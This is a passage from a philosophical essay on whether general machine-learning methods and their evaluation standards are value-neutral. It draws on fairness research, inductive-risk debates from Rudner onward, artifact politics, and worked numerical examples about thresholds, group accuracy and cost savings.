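Judges add a further difficulty. Suppose the tool is guaranteed to recommend detention equally often in two racial groups, say for 20% of each. The city judge always follows the recommendation, so the detention rates are equal. The rural judge releases half of the people recommended for detention in one group but only a quarter in the other, so the detention rates there are 10% and 15%. The guarantee still holds for the tool's recommendations, but it no longer describes what happens to defendants. Designers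 could include the judge's habits in the model, but Selbst and colleagues point out that a system adapted this closely to one court is no longer portable.

Both courts could use the same optimiser, but the trained score transferred poorly, and the promise of fairness did not transfer at all. The example therefore does little to weaken the claim that an optimiser is general, but it greatly weakens papers that present fairness itself as a portable module, such as a "wrapper" that is supposed to make the output of any classifier fair. If fairness depends partly on judges, bus services and local law, then whether a procedure is fair depends partly on where people use it.

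### What 100 influential papers contained

If generality takes this much local work, one might expect papers on new methods to mention it. The best evidence on what they do mention is a content analysis by Birhane and colleagues, which covers the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in two pairs of years a decade apart. Six researchers read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, more than 3,500 sentences in total, and marked every property presented as desirable. They began with a short list of ethical principles and user rights from earlier literature, tested it together on ten papers, and added new values as they found them. After merging near-synonyms, they had 59 values.

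After performance and generalisation, the most common values were building on past work (88%), quantitative evidence (85%), efficiency (84%) and novelty (77%). No paper mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons, although the annotators had specifically looked for such values.

The researchers also graded how each paper explained its choice of project. Besides the 68 that mentioned no societal need, 17 named one without explaining how the project connected to it. Eleven gave some explanation and four gave a rigorous one, so only 15% explained the connection at all. One paper discussed possible harm and another mentioned it. Papers on face-swapping and on identifying people in images did neither.

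Their reading of what authors meant by generalisation bears most directly on the premise. Papers typically offered good results on several datasets as evidence that a method generalised, but rarely justified the choice of datasets or gave a reason to expect similar results elsewhere. Authors would mention a use such as object detection in the introduction and not return to it. This is evidence that papers leave out the work of fitting a method to a setting, but not that the methods fail when somebody does that work.

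The share of the papers with at least one corporate author rose from 24% in 2008 and 2009 to 55% in 2018 and 2019. The share with corporate ties through either authorship or funding rose from 45% to 79%. For the largest technology firms, the share rose from 13% to 47% by authorship and from 21% to 66% by either kind of tie. Another study, which Birhane and colleagues cite, found corporate authors on 30% of all ICML papers and 35% of all NeurIPS papers in 2019, so the most cited papers seem to have been especially likely to have corporate authors.

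Birhane and colleagues argue that the papers' values fit their corporate ties, because large firms can best exploit methods that scale. They note that 84% of the papers valued efficiency, but only 15% of those valued needing few resources. This fit suggests corporate influence, but a count of affiliations can't show that companies caused the preference. University researchers without company money also had reasons to like fast methods.

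The study has other limits, some of which the researchers acknowledge. They deliberately chose influential papers and do not claim that the percentages hold for the whole field, so a margin of error would be misleading. They also trained simple text classifiers on their annotations and ran them on all NeurIPS and ICML papers from 2008 to 2020. The values appeared with broadly similar relative frequency, but most of the classifiers performed so poorly that the researchers advise scepticism about the result. Agreement between human annotators was better. Pairs of them read 40% of the papers and agreed on 87% of decisions about values in sentences. On which values each paper contained, their agreement beyond chance was 0.45 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which the researchers call moderate. The newest annotated papers are from 2019, which is old for machine learning.

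The hardest question is how to interpret a paper's silence about a value. Birhane and colleagues see the page limit as useful, since authors who are short of space have to show what they consider most important, or at least what they think reviewers want. That seems right for the values that papers express, but less convincing for the ones that are absent. An author who proves a bound on the error of a linear model may have nothing specific to say about justice, so we can infer little from her silence about whether she cares. We can infer much more when an author publishes a better way to swap faces and doesn't discuss the obvious harm.

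### Computational capture

*Dead Zone of Accountability* (Kou, Calacci and Lin, 2025) offers an explanation for such omissions in "computational capture", which it defines as the processes by which computational goals exclude or sideline social and practical ones. One form is methodological rigidity. Once a field accepts a better score as the mark of success, it tends to treat work tied to a particular place as minor. The paper cites a group of computer-networking researchers who tried to define innovation in other terms, had papers rejected as irrelevant and trivial, and compromised on how they presented their societal impact. The other form is control by an elite of funders and leading laboratories, which set the standards for publication and benefit from keeping them.

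The networking researchers reported on their own rejections, and authors are not the best judges of why reviewers reject their papers. But the mechanism is plausible, and it would explain why researchers who care about uses still leave them out of their papers.

Kou and colleagues also use the term "generality debt", from earlier work by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, for relying on a tool's flexibility to put off difficult engineering, scientific or societal decisions. The rural court would face one of these postponed decisions when its staff discover that somebody should have distinguished defendants who fled from those who had no bus to court. Postponing a decision can be reasonable, because an optimiser's inventor can't decide what a missed hearing means in every county and the court is better placed to do so. It becomes a problem when the court doesn't know that the decision still has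 to be made, perhaps because a label such as "risk" or "fair" made the matter look settled.

Their main demand is that researchers defend what they call social claims, statements that a method will bring some benefit or work in practice. A believer in purpose neutrality can easily comply by deleting these claims, since a paper on a method with no particular purpose should neither promise cures nor warn of surveillance. Kou and colleagues object that reviewers and funders would infer the benefits anyway, because the culture of the field rewards useful-sounding research. This is true but doesn't quite answer the proposal, since it would make authors answerable for claims they had carefully avoided making. The demand is stronger against authors who mention medicine to motivate a method but call it general when asked about its use by police.

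They also maintain that even basic research is not neutral between applications, because it responds to what funders such as the US Defense Department want. Here they seem to confuse why a method exists with how general it is. A method developed for a funder's purpose can still be general, and some funders, such as IARPA, have asked for general methods.

### Judging research by its use

If the field's standards lead researchers to overlook how methods are used, the field could change those standards. Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact Requires Expanding and Strengthening*, find that even conference tracks for socially useful research most clearly reward projects that both invent a new method and deploy it. This gives researchers a reason to steer a charity or a health department towards problems that might yield a novel algorithm, even when the partner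 would gain more from a standard one. Wilder and Zhou want researchers to get credit for applying an existing method well, and for developing a method with a plausible route to practice even if the same team does not deploy it. They also want stricter evaluation of deployments, so that putting a system into use doesn't count as success by itself.

They recommend comparing each complex model with a prediction from a single variable, which recent studies have found to perform about as well in some cases. Organisations rarely keep the same columns of data, so a model with 200 inputs may be impossible to test elsewhere. A single-variable model may be less general in theory, but any organisation that records the variable can test and use it. They also advise researchers to design for the people who will maintain a system after the students on the project leave.

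Similarly, NeurIPS's *Main Track Handbook* (2026) asks authors to choose one of five contribution types, including "Use-Inspired", for work whose main contribution is tied to a real-world use. NeurIPS's *2026 Reviewing Guidelines* (2026) state that the use must come from needs that people outside the conference already had, and that authors should not construct it to make a method look interesting. The guidelines tell reviewers to expect unfamiliar datasets, check that the measures of success suit the use, and compare new methods with the non-machine-learning approaches people commonly use. Originality doesn't require a new method, but a paper should still offer insights that guide the development of methods.

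For these papers, NeurIPS has in effect given up the idea that reviewers can judge a contribution without considering its use. But authors have to opt in, and the conference expects most of them to choose "General" instead. The new type therefore gives a better chance to researchers who want their work judged by its use, but leaves the usual way of judging methods largely unchanged.

### Why any science that travels has to abstract

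One reply to this critique is that every science leaves things out, which is how its results become useful to people working on other problems. The formula for the standard error of a mean, σ/√n, works for both barley yields and blood pressure because nothing in it is specific to either. Farmers and doctors would both be worse off if statisticians had treated each subject as unique. Selbst and colleagues accept that abstraction is essential to computer science and that machine learning spread to so many areas because of it. de Troya (2025) adds that some abstraction is inevitable whenever people from separate disciplines exchange information, although it can remove nuance that matters for social problems.

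The critics abstract too. Selbst and colleagues work out their five traps mainly on pretrial risk scores, then expect designers to watch for them in hiring as well. Birhane and colleagues reduce thousands of sentences to 59 categories and a set of percentages. Abstraction makes both pieces of research more useful. This doesn't refute the critics, but their objection has to be that machine-learning researchers leave out the wrong things, or don't tell anyone what they have left out, rather than that they abstract at all.

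The critics have a good case on that narrower ground. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, is as abstract as any optimiser, and it works for both helium and air. Textbooks also explain that it becomes inaccurate at high pressure and near the point where a gas condenses, so an engineer who ignores these limits is responsible for the error. Papers on learning methods often state their mathematical conditions with similar care, for instance that examples are drawn independently from one population. They seldom state the other conditions a good result depends on, such as that the label records the outcome the user cares about, or that people will act on the prediction as the designer assumed. Selbst and colleagues ask even researchers who work far from any application to state the contextual limits of their results.

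Some of this is compatible with purpose neutrality. An author can warn that labels must match what the user cares about without having any hospital or court in mind. But there are far too many such conditions to cover in one paper, and to know which are likely to fail, the author would have to learn something about the places where people will use the method.

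## Whether technical standards can be free of values

Reviewers might seem to need less of this local knowledge than authors do. An author who says that a method will help hospitals ought to know something about hospitals, but a reviewer only has to decide whether the method is better than the alternatives, which can be done by comparing their scores. The premise that standards can be neutral depends on this difference. Since the 1950s, philosophers of science have debated a closely related question, whether a scientist can judge a hypothesis without considering how bad a mistake would be. Several have recently applied the argument to machine learning.

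### An ideal with a narrow scope

The value-free ideal is the view that moral and political values should play no part in judging scientific claims. Few of its defenders deny that such values influence which diseases people study or how they treat volunteers. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas explains that philosophers who wanted to keep science above the cultural conflicts of the 1930s and 1940s distinguished the context of discovery, in which scientists come up with ideas, from the context of justification, in which they test them. These philosophers held that only reason and evidence belonged in the context of justification.

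The ideal also permits values that help scientists choose between hypotheses, which they need because any set of data fits many hypotheses. In 1977 Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, listed accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Philosophers call these values epistemic because they seem to lead towards the truth. Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, adopts a more exact name for the ideal, "epistemic-values-only-in-scientific-inference". A defender of the ideal can therefore agree with Birhane and colleagues that machine-learning papers are full of values such as performance and generalisation, but argue that these values are epistemic and so permitted.

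### Rudner's argument from inductive risk

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, thought that earlier critics of the ideal had argued badly. They had pointed out that people choose to have science at all, that scientists choose their problems, and that scientists are human beings with prejudices. But the first two choices come before the research, and prejudice is a fault that a good scientist tries to correct. Rudner wanted to find a value judgment that even a perfect scientist could not avoid. Audi (1982), in *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance*, sets out his argument in numbered steps, roughly as follows:

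1. Scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad, morally, a mistake would be.
4. So scientists, as scientists, make value judgments.

In an example of Rudner's, a laboratory tests whether a drug contains a lethal dose of poison, and a factory tests whether a batch of belt buckles is defective. Most people would demand much better evidence about the drug, because a mistake could kill someone. Philosophers now call this the argument from inductive risk, where inductive risk is the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had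 ever framed the problem that way.

Statisticians make this choice whenever they set a significance level. A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm in one of every twenty cases where there is nothing to find. A test at the 1% level gives fewer false alarms but misses more real effects. Rudner quoted a textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about the usual levels. Machine-learning reviewers face the same choice when they decide how big a benchmark lead must be to show that one method is better than another. Accepting a lead that was only luck will waste a little time if the method is used to sort holiday photographs, but it may do much more harm if the method is used to screen for cancer.

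Rudner wanted scientists to be precise about the value judgments they were making, not to relax their standards. He thought that a scientist who makes such judgments unconsciously leaves part of the method "scientifically out of control".

### Two replies, from Jeffrey and Levi

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require value judgments, and concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses. He imagined a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of live virus. A physician wants to give it to children and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. The probability could be high enough for the monkeys but too low for the children, so a scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe will serve one of her two clients badly. If she reports the probability instead, the physician and the vet can each decide whether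 to use the vaccine.

The calculation that each of them has to make is short. For a doctor, let p be the probability that a patient has a disease, C_FP the cost of treating a healthy patient (a false positive), and C_FN the cost of leaving a sick one untreated (a false negative). On average, treating costs (1 − p) × C_FP and not treating costs p × C_FN. Treating is therefore the better choice when

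p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. A patient with a probability of 0.3 should get the treatment in the second case but not in the first. Judgments about how bad each mistake is affect only the threshold, so two doctors who disagree about them can still use the same p.

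Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that a scientist who reports that the probability is p has accepted the hypothesis that it is p, and so has made a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but counted this among the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that textbooks print Maxwell's equations as laws, with no probability attached. Jeffrey was more confident that scientists should not accept hypotheses than that they should report probabilities. Philosophers usually cite him for the second claim, but as Sterkenburg notes in *Values in Machine Learning*, he wrote only that he seemed "driven to" it.

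The philosopher Isaac Levi disagreed with both men in 1960. According to Audi, who largely sides with him, Levi held that scientists do accept hypotheses, but that accepting a hypothesis differs from acting on it for a particular purpose. A chemist can believe that a drug is harmless and still refuse to put it on sale before further tests. Levi agreed that scientists need a minimum standard of evidence, but thought they could take it from the rules of inference they are already committed to, without making any further value judgment. He left open whether those rules would give every scientist the same minimum. Audi adds that choosing such a standard involves some kind of evaluation, but that Rudner never showed the evaluation had to be moral.

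Benchmarks give machine-learning reviewers something like Levi's rules, since reviewers don't have to invent a standard for each paper. But the people who chose a benchmark's score may have had moral or practical reasons for their choice. If so, reviewers who use the score are relying on those reasons, even if they don't know them.

### Programs that report probabilities

Many learning methods seem to implement Jeffrey's reply. A classifier trained with the negative-logarithm loss can report a 30% chance of a tumour instead of a yes or no. One hospital can then order a biopsy above 10% and another only above 50%, without either retraining the model. The researcher supplies the probability and the hospital decides how bad each kind of error is, which is the division of labour that purpose neutrality needs.

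Johnson accepts that a restricted ideal of this kind might survive if it covered only the steps that update probabilities on fixed evidence, but thinks it would make machine-learning programs implausibly limited. This seems too pessimistic about methods. A self-driving car must either brake or not, but its manufacturer can choose the threshold for braking, just as the hospital chooses its threshold.

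A more serious problem is that the probabilities are never perfect, and different users care about different errors in them. Suppose that half of a hospital's patients have an 8% chance of a tumour and the other half a 45% chance. Model 1 estimates 12% for the first group and 45% for the second, while Model 2 estimates 8% and 55%. A doctor who orders a biopsy above 10% would make the right decision for every patient using Model 2, but using Model 1 she would also biopsy the whole low-risk group, whose true risk is below her threshold. A doctor with a threshold of 50% would make the right decision for every patient using Model 1, but using Model 2 she would biopsy the higher-risk group by mistake.

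Model 1 has the lower expected negative-logarithm loss, so a reviewer who relies on that score will recommend the worse model for the doctor who is more afraid of missing tumours. This problem would not arise if the models reported every patient's true risk. As long as they don't, whoever picks the score also decides which errors matter most, and to do this well they need to know something about the decisions people will base on the model.

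### A choice between two good scores

Probabilities do even less to settle how to weigh one group of people against another. Suppose that 90% of the people in a test set belong to a majority and 10% to a minority. Method A classifies 96% of the majority and 86% of the minority correctly, which makes 95% overall. Method B classifies 94% of each group correctly. For every 1,000 people, they make these mistakes:

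| | Majority (900 people) | Minority (100 people) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 36 | 14 | 50 |
| Method B | 54 | 6 | 60 |

Method A has higher average accuracy than method B but lower worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy for whichever group a method serves worst. Both scores are precise and reproducible, but a reviewer cannot determine from them which score to use.

She might choose A because she thinks every mistake counts the same, so fewer is better. Or she might think that mistakes matter more when they affect people who are already treated worse. If a mistake about a member of the minority counts more than 2.25 times as much as one about a member of the majority, B is better, because it makes eight fewer mistakes about the minority and 18 more about the majority. Either way, she has made a moral judgment. Average accuracy also puts a weight on each group, though it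 may look neutral because it is familiar.

Her reason could also be purely factual. In a city where the minority makes up 30% of patients, A's average falls to 93% and B's stays at 94%, so B wins on both scores. A's advantage on the test set therefore applies only to places with a similar 90:10 split. This reason involves no moral values, so it is compatible with the value-free ideal, but it contradicts the premise of neutral standards because the reviewer had to ask where people would use the method.

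A conference could publish both methods with their results for each group and leave the choice to the hospitals, much as Jeffrey wanted to leave the decision to the physician and the vet. But someone still has to decide which groups to report, and reviewers still have to rank the methods because the conference can accept only a limited number of papers.

### How deep learning changed the test

Standards in machine learning have changed over time, partly for reasons other than the discovery of better ways to find the truth. In *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, the philosopher Ravit Dotan and the computer scientist Smitha Milli argue that the rise of deep learning changed how researchers compare methods, in ways that favoured deep learning. AlexNet beat the runner-up at ImageNet in 2012 by about ten percentage points. In the preceding sixteen months, Jürgen Schmidhuber's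 team had won four other computer-vision contests with neural networks, but those wins had far less effect on the field.

Dotan and Milli think ImageNet's size was an important part of the difference. Its 2010 competition had about 1.46 million images, while PASCAL VOC, the established contest it ran alongside, had fewer than 20,000. After AlexNet, more researchers came to believe they could make progress simply by using larger datasets and more computing power. The computing power used to train leading models had been doubling about every two years, but began doubling every three or four months. Deep learning does especially well when data and computing power are plentiful.

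Suppose method X reaches 85% accuracy with a thousand training examples and 90% with a million, while method Y reaches 70% with a thousand and 97% with a million. Y wins a contest on a dataset the size of ImageNet, but a clinic with a thousand scans of a rare disease should choose X. Pretrained models have reduced this difference, but a clinic that downloads one depends on whoever could afford to collect the images and train the network.

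Dotan and Milli see this dependence as one of the political values in the newer standards. A field that compares methods without counting the cost of data and computers favours rich companies, and it gives researchers no reason to collect less personal data or use less energy. Even cheap computing would not entirely solve the problem, because smaller laboratories would still rely on the firms that provide it. Accuracy itself can conflict with other values. American law forbids lenders to reject applicants for being single, even if the data show that single people repay less often than married people. A benchmark that rewards accuracy from any source may still rank a model that breaks this rule first, even if a defender of neutral standards treats the rule as one about lending, with no bearing on the method.

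Dotan and Milli's historical argument is persuasive, since a contest with 20,000 pictures would not have shown what models could do with a million. They are less convincing when they claim that people committed to different kinds of model can't agree on how to compare them. By 2014 nearly all the entries to the ImageNet competition used deep learning. Many researchers must therefore have cared enough about error rates to abandon the methods they knew. Dotan and Milli also listed logical reasoning among deep learning's weaknesses, and neural networks have since become far better at it. Scale therefore looks like a very good bet for improving capability, but better results can't settle whether the field should have ignored how much data and computing it required.

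### Whether simplicity is a political choice

Johnson argues for the more ambitious claim that even a superhuman engineer with no interests of her own could not build a value-free algorithm for decisions about real people. Setting aside biased data and the commercial pressure on engineers, she starts from the fact that data alone never single out one conclusion, so every learning method needs further assumptions. Some scientists and philosophers write as if machine learning could draw conclusions from data alone. Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, calls this the "theory-free ideal" and argues that researchers who pursue it tend to do bad science, for instance by mistaking their own arbitrary modelling choices for discoveries. But someone can agree that learning requires assumptions and still doubt that any of them have to be political.

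Johnson draws on the philosopher Helen Longino, who compared Kuhn's list of values for judging theories with another from feminist work on science, which includes novelty, a willingness to recognise many different kinds of thing, applicability to human needs, and the diffusion of power. The two lists can conflict. Kuhn's consistency favours theories that agree with accepted ones, but if the accepted theories ignore women, a feminist has good reason to prefer novelty. Johnson uses the comparison to argue that anybody who prefers one list to the other needs a reason, which will be partly political, and that a value such as simplicity takes on the politics of the society in which people apply it.

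Johnson's example is the sleeping pill Ambien, which American regulators approved in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. Two decades later, researchers found that women were getting nearly twice as much as they should, and many still had enough of the drug in their bodies the next morning to impair their driving. The clinical trials had not accounted for average differences in metabolism. She attributes this to a preference for simplicity in a society that treats men as the standard case. Machine-learning engineers face a similar choice between a simple model that fits one pattern to everyone and a flexible one that lets groups differ. If Method A got its 86% by applying the majority's pattern to the minority, simplicity would be partly to blame.

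The Ambien case is good evidence that a preference for simplicity can protect a prejudice, but weaker evidence that correcting that prejudice required a moral value. The recommended dose was factually wrong for women, so a researcher who cared only about accuracy would also have had reason to test them separately.

Sterkenburg finds Johnson's argument too quick, although he agrees that values enter the design of learning algorithms. He thinks a developer who builds in an assumption because she believes it is true has an epistemic reason for it. For example, the convolutional network that Yann LeCun and his colleagues trained in 1989 to read handwritten zip codes looks for the same small patterns all over the image, because a curve is still a curve if it is written slightly further to the left. Justifying this design doesn't seem to require politics. Sterkenburg adds that if nothing can ultimately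 justify learning from experience, as David Hume's sceptical argument suggests, moral values can't justify it either, so a gap in the epistemic reasons doesn't automatically leave room for moral ones.

He suggests treating the choice of loss function, and any fairness requirement, as part of the problem statement. A developer who wants high worst-group accuracy has specified what she wants to learn, and can then look for the best way to learn it on purely epistemic grounds. He concedes that this separation becomes hard to maintain when people design real algorithms, since practical considerations affect their assumptions too. The distinction is useful but gives reviewers little help, because a benchmark supplies both the problem and the score, so anyone who ranks methods by it has already accepted somebody's statement of the problem.

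### What defenders of the ideal can keep

The philosopher Gregor Betz argued in 2013 that scientists can avoid inductive risk by hedging. They can spell out the uncertainties about a drug, rather than declare it safe, in a statement so cautious that nobody could reasonably doubt it. People with very different politics can likewise accept the statement "Method A classified 96% of the majority and 86% of the minority correctly on this test set." Betz's motive was democratic, since he held that citizens and their representatives should decide how serious different mistakes are, and that a scientist who quietly builds her own weights into a finding makes that decision for them.

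In 2018 Liam Kofi Bright revived a related defence from W. E. B. Du Bois, the American sociologist and civil-rights campaigner. Du Bois thought that scientists should seek only the truth in their research, partly so that the public would trust them and partly so that the people best placed to use their results could do so. But he also hoped that sound research would help to end racial injustice.

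Stamenkovic (2023) argues more moderately that scientists should minimise the influence of values from outside science when they accept or reject claims, without expecting to exclude it. He says critics have not properly answered the original reasons for the value-free ideal, which were to protect the truth of scientific knowledge, the autonomy of those who use it and the public's trust. Dressel, in *Inductive risk*, defends the ideal in its most abstract form, arguing that inductive risk does not force a perfect scientist, who reasons in an idealised Bayesian way, to make moral judgments. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, argues that real scientists who advise governments have to make such judgments for practical reasons, whatever form their advice takes. Both could be right, but a reviewer with a deadline and a limited number of papers to accept is much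 more like Steele's adviser than Dressel's perfect scientist.

The appeal to autonomy is especially strong for developers of general methods, who can't know most of their users. Tuning a method for average accuracy makes a moral choice for every hospital that downloads it, just as tuning it for worst-group accuracy does, though probably with less thought. A program that lets users set the weights would better respect the hospitals' autonomy, although many users would presumably leave the default in place.

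### Proper and improper influence

Someone who thinks values unavoidably influence technical standards still has to distinguish good influences from bad ones. Suppose one reviewer asks for separate results for a minority group because the average could conceal serious harm to them. Another opposes border control and therefore refuses to believe that a border agency's classifier scored 95%. Both let their morals affect their reviews, but the first is asking for more evidence, while the second is ignoring the evidence he has.

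*Demarcating value demarcation in ML* considers the value-free ideal "dead and buried" in machine learning, though it acknowledges that philosophers of science still debate it. It sorts proposals for separating proper from improper uses of values by whether they focus on the values themselves, their consequences, the role they play, their fit with other people's expectations, or the social system in which the research happens. The proposals about roles are the most useful for judging the two reviewers. Heather Douglas lets values influence how much evidence a claim needs, but not serve directly as grounds for accepting or rejecting it. *The importance of values for science* (Douglas 2023) again includes judging whether the evidence is sufficient among the proper uses of values. Elizabeth Anderson allows values to influence an inquiry as long as they don't settle its conclusion in advance.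 By either test, the first reviewer behaves properly and the second does not, and a hospital may set its threshold at 10% because it is especially concerned about missing tumours.

*Demarcating value demarcation in ML* also proposes that any good way of drawing the line should produce systems that are adequate for their purpose, given their users, methods and background assumptions. It maintains that nobody can endorse or reject a system in the abstract. Applying this view to methods would rule out any neutral standard, since a general optimiser has no single purpose to be adequate for.

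Reviewers can still rank methods without considering their uses whenever one is at least as good as the other in every respect that any user might care about. For example, a third method that classified 97% of the majority and 95% of the minority correctly, and was also cheaper to run and easier to understand, would be better than A or B for practically any hospital. But such cases are probably uncommon. Even in LeCun's table of results on handwritten digits, the simple linear classifier that performed worst was also smaller and needed less computation than LeNet-5.

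## Whether a general method favours some uses over others

A method that works better than its rivals for every hospital will probably also work better for border agencies and blackmailers. This seems harmless under the premise of even effect, which is that a method that helps everybody does not favour harmful uses over good ones. People often support the premise by saying that tools are morally neutral. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, quotes the mathematician Hannah Fry, who wrote that no object or algorithm is good or evil in itself. Her example was GPS, which engineers invented for launching nuclear missiles and which people now use to deliver pizzas.

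A method without values of its own can still help some uses more than others, just as a drought hurts farmers more than bankers. Defenders and critics therefore can't settle whether a method favours some uses just by showing whether it contains values.

### Two claims about politics in technology

*Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1980) makes two easily confused claims. One is that the design of a particular device can settle a dispute in a community. Winner's example was the overpasses that the planner Robert Moses built over Long Island's parkways. He argued that Moses deliberately made them too low for buses, which kept Black New Yorkers who relied on public transport away from the beaches. Some historians dispute this story. Heyndels replies that the neutrality thesis is that artifacts *cannot* embody moral values, so even an imaginary racist bridge would refute it.

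Winner also claims that some technologies require a particular political order, or are at least strongly compatible with one, whatever the details of their design. He gave the example of the atomic bomb, which a state can hardly keep without a strict chain of command.

The claim about design is a weak objection to general methods. Moses's overpasses would have carried traffic just as well a metre higher, so the fault lay in their design rather than in bridge-building. Similarly, a border agency may determine who gets into a country by how it sets up its face-recognition system, but this is little evidence about the optimiser used to train the system. The claim about political order is a stronger objection, because changing a design detail can't fix the problem. Dotan and Milli's complaint that deep learning favours rich companies is the weaker version of this claim. Deep learning may be very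 compatible with concentrated power, but it does not require it, since small laboratories also train neural networks.

### Looking for a value in a blueprint

The philosopher Joseph Pitt gave the fullest defence of neutral technology in *Guns Don't Kill, People Kill* (2014). As Miller reconstructs the argument in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, if artifacts contain values in any interesting sense, people must be able to identify those values from the artifacts. They can't, so artifacts contain values only trivially or not at all. Pitt asks his reader to look at the blueprint of one of Robert Moses's overpasses and point to the racism. The blueprint gives numbers for the bridge's height and the roadbed's depth, but nothing marks either number as a value.

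The trivial sense comes from Rudner's argument. Pitt accepts that engineers make a value judgment when they choose between a safe way of casting a concrete ceiling and a cheaper, less certain one. But he argues that other human decisions involve values too, so this is not special to technology.

Miller answers that values can be present without anyone noticing. City benches with high bars between the seats stop homeless people from lying down, and most passers-by give the bars no thought. An investigator can still identify the value by asking why the bars are there. Miller proposes a test: an artifact embodies a value if its function is value-laden, if it needs certain physical features to perform that function effectively, and if those features have no other reasonable justification. He also argues that such values are not trivial, because material things last. By his account, Moses's bridges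 kept buses out long after public opinion had turned against segregation.

Most general methods would not meet these conditions. The obvious justification for each step of an ordinary optimiser is that it helps lower the loss. A method that can depict a person from only five photographs is a harder case. It suits impersonators, but it also suits a family with few pictures of a dead grandfather, so the feature has another reasonable justification. But Miller offers his test only as a sufficient condition, so a method that doesn't meet it may still embody values in some other way. His point about endurance also applies less well to methods, because a hospital can often replace its optimiser by changing a line of code, whereas New York would have to rebuild its bridges.

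Heyndels agrees with Miller's conclusion but finds some of his replies to Pitt unconvincing. In Heyndels's view, Pitt's challenge seems hard only because it describes artifacts in purely physical terms, such as stone and pavement. A proper description includes an artifact's purpose, which investigators can discover. This argument helps with benches, but much less with an optimiser, whose function is to minimise whatever loss somebody gives it.

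Heyndels also mentions a weaker neutrality thesis, that artifacts do embody values but always conflicting ones that "cancel each other out". He doubts that such a calculation makes sense. The premise of even effect applies the same idea to consequences, which people can at least try to add up.

### When a court starts to predict

The philosophers Emanuele Ratti and Federica Russo bring the argument closer to machine learning. Most philosophers who write about values in science ask how values influence methods. Ratti and Russo argue that methods also promote values, sometimes values that nobody had in mind when choosing the method.

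Ratti and Russo's main example is the risk score that American judges consult when sentencing offenders. Some people think a sentence should give offenders what they deserve, based on the harm they did and what they intended. Others think it should protect the public from future crimes. Most machine learning from labelled examples produces predictions. A forecast of who will reoffend is what a judge needs to protect the public, but it is almost no help in deciding what an offender deserves. Ratti and Russo therefore argue that a court that adopts the tool has already framed sentencing as crime control. Even asking whether the software is better than a judge comes to mean asking whether it predicts crime better. This would be true even if the data were unbiased and the model ignored every morally irrelevant fact about the offender.

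They say the method "promotes" this view of punishment, rather than causing it, because judges can ignore the score. A court could instead train a model on past sentences to predict what judges thought offenders deserved. But that model would only reproduce earlier judges' decisions, and someone who cares about desert wants to know whether those decisions were right.

The argument shows that learning from examples is more useful to institutions that want forecasts than to others, but not that the method favours harm. Hospitals also want forecasts, and nobody objects that predicting tumours distorts the purpose of medicine. The argument is strongest against the decision to use machine learning in court at all. A new optimiser that trains the same risk score in half the time adds little to the problem.

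### One saving, two projects

A clearer difficulty for even effect comes from economics. Imagine a method that halves the cost of training any model, whatever the model is for. Technically, the gain could hardly be more equal. Now consider two projects that each cost $10 million before the method appeared:

| | Fraud with imitated voices | Diagnosis of a rare disease |
|---|---|---|
| Worth to its backer | $6 million | $20 million |
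| Cost before | $10 million | $10 million |
| Cost after | $5 million | $5 million |
| Other obstacle | None | Waiting for a licence |
| Effect of the method | Goes ahead | Still waiting |

The fraudsters held back when they would have lost $4 million, but a $5 million saving means they stand to make $1 million, so they go ahead. The hospital saves the same amount, but it could already afford its project, the regulator works no faster, and no patient gets a diagnosis sooner. The equal savings have led to a new harm, while the only new benefit is to the hospital's budget.

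The reverse can also happen. Suppose a charity values a model for spotting crop disease at $6 million, while the fraudsters value theirs at $20 million but can't get the voice recordings they need. Halving the cost lets the charity go ahead, but the fraudsters still can't. In general, when the cost of a project falls from c to c/2, the projects that newly go ahead are those that their backers value at between c/2 and c and that face no other obstacle. Nobody can tell from the method's code whether those projects are mostly good or mostly harmful.

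If a method raises the total good B by a fraction g_B and the total harm H by a different fraction g_H, the net change is

g_B × B − g_H × H

An author who has decided that machine learning is good for the world can't conclude that her own method is, because the method may add more harm than good. Suppose machine learning does good worth 100 and harm worth 40, and a new method raises the good by 2% and the harm by 10%. The method adds 2 in good and 4 in harm, a net loss of 2. The reverse is also possible. If the good is worth 40 and the harm 100, a method that raises the good by 10% and the harm by 2% produces a net gain of 2.

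Making a general method cheaper may favour some uses over others. Licensing delays people who obey the law, but fraudsters don't apply for licences, so they are probably held back more by a lack of money. This is some reason to expect cheaper methods to reach criminals first. But laws also deter many harmful projects by companies with a reputation to lose, and many good projects lack only money. Settling the question would take a survey of stalled projects and the reasons for the delays.

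The technical gain from a general method may itself differ between users. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new algorithms do little for small training runs and much more for large ones. He illustrates this with mixture of experts, a design in which only part of a network works on each input. In his invented figures, it makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 arithmetic operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. A student's $100 training run would cost about $91, while a company's $10 million run would cost $2.5 million. Small-time fraudsters and rural clinics alike would gain almost nothing from such a method. This makes Winner's claim about political order more exact, since the algorithm mostly helps organisations that are already large, even though anyone may use it.

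### Where computer-vision research went

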